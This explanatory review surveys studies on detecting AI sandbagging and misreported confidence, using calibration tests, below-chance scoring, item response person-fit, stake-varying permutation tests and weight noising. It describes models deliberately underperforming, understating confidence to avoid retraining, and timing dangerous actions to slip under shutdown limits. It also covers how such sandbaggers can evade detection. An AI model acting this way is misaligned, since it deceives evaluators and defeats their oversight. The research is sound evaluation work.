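Matching a model's probability reports to outcomes and matching them to the model's own uncertainty are separate goals. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) calls these factual and faithful calibration, and notes that earlier work found a trade-off between them. Its training method gives more weight to faithful calibration and includes a reward based on the Brier score to preserve factual calibration.

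A developer can also produce merged reports by accident. Suppose 70% of a small model's answers are right, and its internal states help to tell which ones, but it reports the same high confidence for all of them. If the developer changes every report to 70%, the new reports will pass the test on similar questions, but users still won't know which answers to trust.

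## What would separate deliberate underperformance or misreporting from error?

Suppose a language model can do 90 of 100 tasks. If it tries its best and reports honestly, it gives each task a 90% chance of success and succeeds at about 90. The table shows what a calibration test finds if the model deliberately underperforms, misreports its chances or does both.

| Reported chance of success | Tasks done | Calibration test | A model with the same record |
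|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | rejects | can do 60%, is overconfident |
| 60% | 60 | passes | can do 60%, is calibrated |
| 60% | 90 | rejects | can do 90%, is underconfident |

In the first two rows the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In the third it does its best but understates its chances of success. The calibration test can't identify sandbagging because it compares reports with performance, while sandbagging is a gap between performance and ability. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that the tester may not know the model's ability.

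A sandbagging model may also miss its target score, as Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) note in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* Suppose a model targets 60% on 100 tasks and overestimates its ability, predicting that it would succeed at every task it tries. It tries 60 tasks and deliberately fails the other 40, but gets only 54 right because it succeeds at 90% of those it tries. Barkan and colleagues expect such shortfalls to be large enough to detect in the models they tested. But if the model reports 60%, the tester needs about 420 tasks to distinguish a true success rate of 54% from one of 60%, and the shortfall would still look like mild overconfidence.

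### Accuracy below chance

Psychologists have a similar problem with people who feign memory loss. They sometimes ask questions with two options. Someone who remembers nothing has to guess, and gets about half right. The probability of guessing 35 or fewer right out of 100 is 0.002, so a score of 35 suggests that the person recognizes the right answers and avoids them. The null model is that the person is guessing, and the method doesn't use stated confidence. It misses most cases, since few people who feign impairment score below chance.

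Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small language models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The prompt told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. To allow for testing 12 combinations of model and subject, Cacioli used a strict threshold of about 6% accuracy or lower.

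None of the 12 combinations came close. The lowest accuracy was 15.6%, for Llama on law questions. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of the questions in each subject. Llama followed it, and its accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points.

Qwen and Phi were able to avoid right answers, since their accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and 3.0% when the prompt told them to pick the option least likely to be correct. They apparently did not take "underperform" to mean avoiding them. A score below chance also isn't proof of a hidden motive, because these models were following an instruction.

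When the prompt told Llama to do badly, it underperformed by favouring certain letters. It chose E for 32% of its answers and F for 26%, although its ordinary answers were spread almost evenly over the ten letters. A model that always picks E is right whenever E is correct, so this strategy moves its accuracy towards 10% but not below. On physics questions where E was correct, Llama's accuracy rose by 33 points under this prompt.

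The order of the options in the original questions might have caused this pattern. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), moved the options to new letters without changing their content. Llama chose E for 51% of its answers before the move and 50% after. It was right 72% of the time when E was correct and 4% when A was, compared with 38% overall under the ordinary prompt.

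This is strong evidence that Llama was choosing largely by position, but weaker evidence that the method would work as a general test. The follow-up's main test, fixed in advance, required Llama to keep the same letter for more than half of the questions after the move. It did so for only 37%, often switching between E, F and G. Cacioli doesn't know how often other unusual prompts would cause a similar shift, so the method has no known false-alarm rate. Only one model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the pattern. A more capable model could choose plausible wrong answers wherever they appear.

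### Failing easy questions and passing hard ones

A tester can also look at which questions a model fails. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses the results of many test-takers to estimate how difficult each question is. In a common version, a test-taker with ability θ passes a question of difficulty b with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. A "person-fit" statistic then measures how unusual a set of passes and failures is for someone of the estimated ability. It takes the logarithm of the probability of the actual results, subtracts the expected value and divides by the standard deviation. Spiegelhalter's z compares a realised with an expected score in much the same way, but uses the model's own reports. Here the probabilities come from other models' results.

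Suppose a model's ability gives it a 90% chance of answering each of ten easy questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of ten hard ones. We expect it to get 9 easy and 3 hard questions right, which gives a person-fit statistic of zero. If it gets 7 easy and 5 hard ones right, the total is still 12, but the statistic is −2.5.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so "sandbagging" in their study means looking safer than usual, not less able. Some of these instructions applied to every request, some only to the type of harm on which the model was weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The person-fit test flagged a model if its statistic was lower than those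 of 90% of 171 ordinary models, which sets the false-alarm rate at 10%.

| Where the model was more cautious | Runs | Caught by person-fit |
|---|---|---|
| its weakest type of harm | 31 | 90% |
| requests with the trigger phrase | 30 | 97% |
| every request | 31 | 35% |

The person-fit test mostly misses a model that is more cautious everywhere, because such a model looks like an ordinary but stricter one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added a second test, which compares each model's score on 40 requests with its own past results. This test caught 84% of the runs in the last row, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of each kind. The second test requires a record from when the model was behaving normally, and using two tests adds false alarms.

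Even a 10% false-alarm rate is a serious limitation if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models sandbag selectively. A test that catches 90% of them would flag 9 sandbaggers and 99 of the 990 honest models, so only about one in twelve flagged models would be a sandbagger.

### Assuming that the model is sandbagging

In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) reverse the usual null model by assuming that the system is sandbagging and looking for evidence that it is merely incapable. The test's error rate is then the chance of wrongly clearing a sandbagger, which may be the more serious mistake when the ability being tested is dangerous.

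The study uses a simulated agent, not a language model. The agent goes through 50 tests and chooses one of five actions in each. Each action has its own probabilities of six outcomes, which score from 0 (safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous). The agent's goal is to score highly, but the evaluators shut it down if its total reaches a limit. If its total stays below the limit, they release it, and it can act without restriction for a further period. Its best strategy is often to sandbag by choosing safer actions than it would if it could not be shut down.

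The alternative is an incapable agent that always takes the safest action and scores 2.4 on average. The tester calculates how probable a given sequence of scores would be from each kind of agent, then divides the incapable agent's probability by the sandbagger's. If the ratio is high enough, the tester clears the agent of sandbagging. Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences of each kind to see how well this works.

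With a limit of 500, the test separated sandbagging agents from incapable ones almost perfectly, however long the agent could expect to be free afterwards. One likely reason is that a sandbagger with a total of 100 after 46 tests can take the most dangerous action in each of the last four without reaching the limit, since they add at most 360 points. An incapable agent would not show this late burst of dangerous actions. With a limit of 100, the test was almost useless if the agent could expect even 100 free steps afterwards. Given the outcome probabilities, even the incapable agent would reach this limit more than half the time, so a sandbagger has to be about as careful as possible throughout.

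Dyer and colleagues suggest hiding from the agent how strict the limit is. Their test also depends on knowing how a sandbagger would act, so an agent that knew about the test could depart from its otherwise best strategy to avoid detection.

### Underperformance without instructions

In the experiments with language models above, the researchers told the models to do badly or to be unusually cautious. These experiments show how a model carries out such an instruction, but not whether it would ever underperform without one.

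In intermediate cases, a prompt describes the consequences of a high score without telling the model to fail. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such cues can be enough to cause underperformance, even in models with no training in deception. On programming tasks, however, models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform and then produced correct code, so a stated intention doesn't prove that the model carried it out. The prompts in *Propensities Please* go further by giving the model a goal, warning that a high score would lead to its modification, and telling it to underperform covertly.

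To sandbag spontaneously, a model would have to find both the motive and the plan itself. Cacioli cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues as evidence that some leading models have underperformed strategically in this way. But the detection rates above come from models instructed to sandbag, and they apply to other sandbaggers only if those fail in the same way. Auditing games that Cacioli attributes to Taylor and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt that they do. One team trained models to sandbag and another tried to detect them. The trained models imitated weaker ones so well that detection methods based on accuracy alone failed.

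### The same questions under different stakes

A tester who doesn't know a model's ability can still check whether its behaviour changes when its answers have consequences for it. Suppose the tester asks six questions twice, in separate conversations, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that adds that a confident model will be retrained.

| Question | Confidence, neutral | Confidence, with stakes | Change |
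|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | −20 |
| 2 | 85% | 70% | −15 |
| 3 | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| 4 | 75% | 65% | −10 |
| 5 | 90% | 85% | −5 |
| 6 | 60% | 65% | +5 |

The changes add up to −55 points. A permutation test measures how unusual this total is. If the added sentence made no difference, the two numbers for each question could equally well have been swapped, which would reverse the sign of the change. Of the 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose the signs, only three give a total of −55 or lower: the actual one, the one with all six changes negative, and the one in which question 5 is positive and question 6 negative. The one-sided p-value is therefore 3/64, or 0.047. With more questions, the computer samples the signs at random and uses the same p-value formula as for simulated outcomes.

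This test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it also works for questions that nobody can yet settle. If the answers are known, the tester can compare accuracy in the same way. Suppose the model that can do 90 of 100 tasks reports 90% and does 90 under the neutral prompt, but reports 60% and does 60 under a prompt in which a high score has bad consequences. Both records pass the calibration test. But suppose 35 tasks succeed only under the neutral prompt and 5 only under the other. If the prompt made no difference, each of these 40 tasks would be equally likely to have succeeded under either prompt, and the probability that 35 or more would succeed only under the neutral one is less than one in a million.

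*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses a design of this kind for gambles. The model chooses between a gamble and a sure amount, both in tokens. Some versions keep the same odds and amounts but add an explanation linking the final number of tokens to a consequence, such as extra computing power for the recipient or money for a person.

Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B the same arithmetic questions under two prompts, one praising caution and the other praising confident, concise answers. They ran each prompt 24 times at medium reasoning effort and 24 times at high. The model hedged in 7 of 48 runs with the caution prompt, compared with 2 of 48 with the confidence prompt, and made 4 confident errors compared with 8. At high effort, it got 19 answers right with the caution prompt and 16 with the confidence prompt.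 At medium effort, the number of correct answers was the same.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that incentives change the mix of errors, but their counts are too small to establish this. If the 12 confident errors were equally likely to occur under either prompt, 8 or more would occur under the prompt that praises confidence 19% of the time. The corresponding figure for the hedges is 9%. Even a clear difference would not have been evidence of strategy, since praising hedging in a prompt is close to requesting it.

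Promises of reward seem to have little effect on accuracy. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found that promised money had no significant effect on models' performance in tasks designed to measure effort. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet fictional coins on their answers, and the small gain in accuracy was not significant either. Both studies tested whether models work harder for a reward, though, and a model might still respond to a threat of retraining.

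### Different rewards in training

Training can also reward a model for misreporting. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for confident language. For comparison, Sahoo trained another copy on ordinary trivia questions with correct answers. The test used token probabilities on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

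The ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the trivia copy and 0.103 for the sycophantic one. Permutation tests comparing the sycophantic copy with the original and with the trivia copy gave p-values of 0.38 and 0.41. Chance alone would produce an ECE of roughly 0.04 with this many questions, so all three were probably miscalibrated, but the study gives no good evidence that sycophancy made it worse. Sahoo acknowledges that the change isn't significant but calls it "consistent directional calibration degradation", which is too strong.

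The study doesn't show that the training was harmless either. The 95% interval for each ECE is about 5 percentage points wide, so a real change of 2 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The questions also contained no planted answers, so a model that overstates its confidence only to please a user would have had no reason to do so.

### Stated confidence and choices

If a model reports a low chance of success but keeps betting on itself, its reports are suspect. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) sets up a comparison of this kind. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and abstaining earns nothing. Someone who wants the highest expected score should answer when p − λ(1 − p) is above zero, or

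p > λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold for answering is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 90% with a penalty of 9. A model that states 80% confidence in an answer should give it in the first case and abstain in the second, but its stated confidence should be the same in both.

Barkan and colleagues tested such choices with programming contracts. In each of 512 sequences, the model received nine offers, one at a time. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, and the model saw the results of the contracts it accepted. Every model could do the same half of the tasks, and none could do the other half. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

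All the models were overconfident, and remained so after repeated failures. But their decisions matched their stated confidence well. At a given level of past profit, nearly all of a model's choices fitted a single threshold: it accepted when its stated confidence was above the threshold and declined when it was below. Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models report their confidence reliably.

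The support is limited because the model gave its probability and then its decision in the same reply, so it could have made its decision fit the number. Asking for the two in separate conversations would be a better test.

The thresholds are also ambiguous. Suppose a model accepts only when it states at least 70%, although 50% would be enough to break even. It may dislike risk, counting a $1 loss as 7/3 times as bad as a $1 gain is good. Or it may be indifferent to risk and state 70% when its own estimate is 50%. Barkan and colleagues assume the first explanation when they calculate the models' risk aversion. A tester could distinguish these explanations by offering gambles with known odds, as in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. If the model accepts a gamble with a 55% chance of winning but declines a task it says it has a 60% chance of completing, dislike of risk can't be the whole explanation.

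The size of a model's bet can also serve as a report of its confidence. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, answers with bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, while those with tiny bets were much less reliable. A model that understated its confidence in words would also have to keep its bets small to avoid contradicting itself.

### Written confidence and token probabilities

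Gaps between a model's written confidence and its token probabilities are very common, though they may look like misreporting. In five models that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) examined, average written confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the average token probability for the same questions.

Models have no plausible motive for many of the gaps between their written confidence and their token probabilities. On multiple-choice questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an expected calibration error of 0.561 for written confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English the two were about equal. It is hard to see why a model would deliberately mislead people only in African languages. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the tone of a prompt can raise written confidence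 without bringing it closer to the token probabilities.

The gap between written confidence and token probabilities is also a poor way to detect deception. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compared the gap in ordinary responses and in responses flagged as deceptive. With each measure scaled by its normal spread, written confidence in the flagged responses was 0.54 units too low for the token probabilities in one model and 0.80 units too high in another. Because the direction differed between models, a tester would not know whether to look for written confidence that is too low or too high.

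Asking a model to express its confidence can change its token probabilities. When Terranova and colleagues asked models for a hedged answer instead of only a letter, the expected calibration error of the letter's token probabilities rose from 0.11 to 0.28. The tester should therefore use the same prompt to measure both expressed confidence and token probabilities, or at least check how much asking for a written number changes the token probabilities.

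A change in the gap between a model's written confidence and its token probability is more informative than the gap itself. Suppose written confidence in an answer falls from 90% to 60% when high confidence is penalized, while the token probability of that answer stays at 88%. If the model also keeps betting on the answer, misreporting becomes a fairly good explanation.

### Prompt sensitivity and the lack of a single belief

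Any difference in results between two prompts might come from the wording rather than the stakes. This objection is serious because models can react strongly to changes that should not matter. Kim and Kang found large shifts in token confidence for identical answers after different prompts. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), changing the units of the payoffs in a game changed one model's rate of cooperation by up to 64 percentage points, although the new units had no consequence for anyone. The five models often moved in opposite directions. Such an effect would be significant in a permutation test on just two prompts, but the test would not show whether the wording or the stakes caused it.

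The tester can measure this sensitivity with neutral rewordings. Suppose the tester writes 19 sentences similar in length and tone to the one about retraining, but that mention no consequences for the model, such as a remark about when the results will be published. The tester adds each of the 20 sentences in turn to the same questions and calculates the model's average confidence with each one. If the sentence about retraining has no special effect, it has only a 5% chance of producing the lowest average. But if it is the only sentence that sounds threatening, the model may be reacting to the tone.

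The same kind of control can show that a difference between channels is stable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* repeated its measurements with a differently worded request for a percentage. Written confidence remained above token probability in all five models, and the gap changed by less than 10 points in four of them, so it did not depend on one phrasing. But errors can also be stable, so this control provides no evidence about motive unless the stakes vary too.

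A model may also have no single belief to misreport, and neutral rewordings can't rule this out. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's written confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. If written confidence mainly expresses readiness to commit, it can differ from the token probability without either being false. It would also match the model's choices even if it estimated success poorly, which further weakens the inference from Barkan and colleagues' contracts.

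This objection matters most for comparisons between channels. Comparing reports from one channel under different stakes doesn't require the tester to decide which channel contains the real belief. If confidence falls only when expressing it would have bad consequences for the model, and by more than any neutral rewording can explain, the report depends on those consequences, whatever it measures. The threat might still have made the model less sure or distracted it, but this would be less likely if its accuracy and bets stayed the same.

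None of these comparisons helps if the model underperforms under every prompt. Dyer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tice and colleagues that added small random changes to the models' internal weights. Such changes would normally be expected to lower a model's score, but they can raise the scores of models prompted or trained to underperform deliberately. A higher score is direct evidence of hidden ability, but the method requires access to the weights, which companies rarely give to outsiders.
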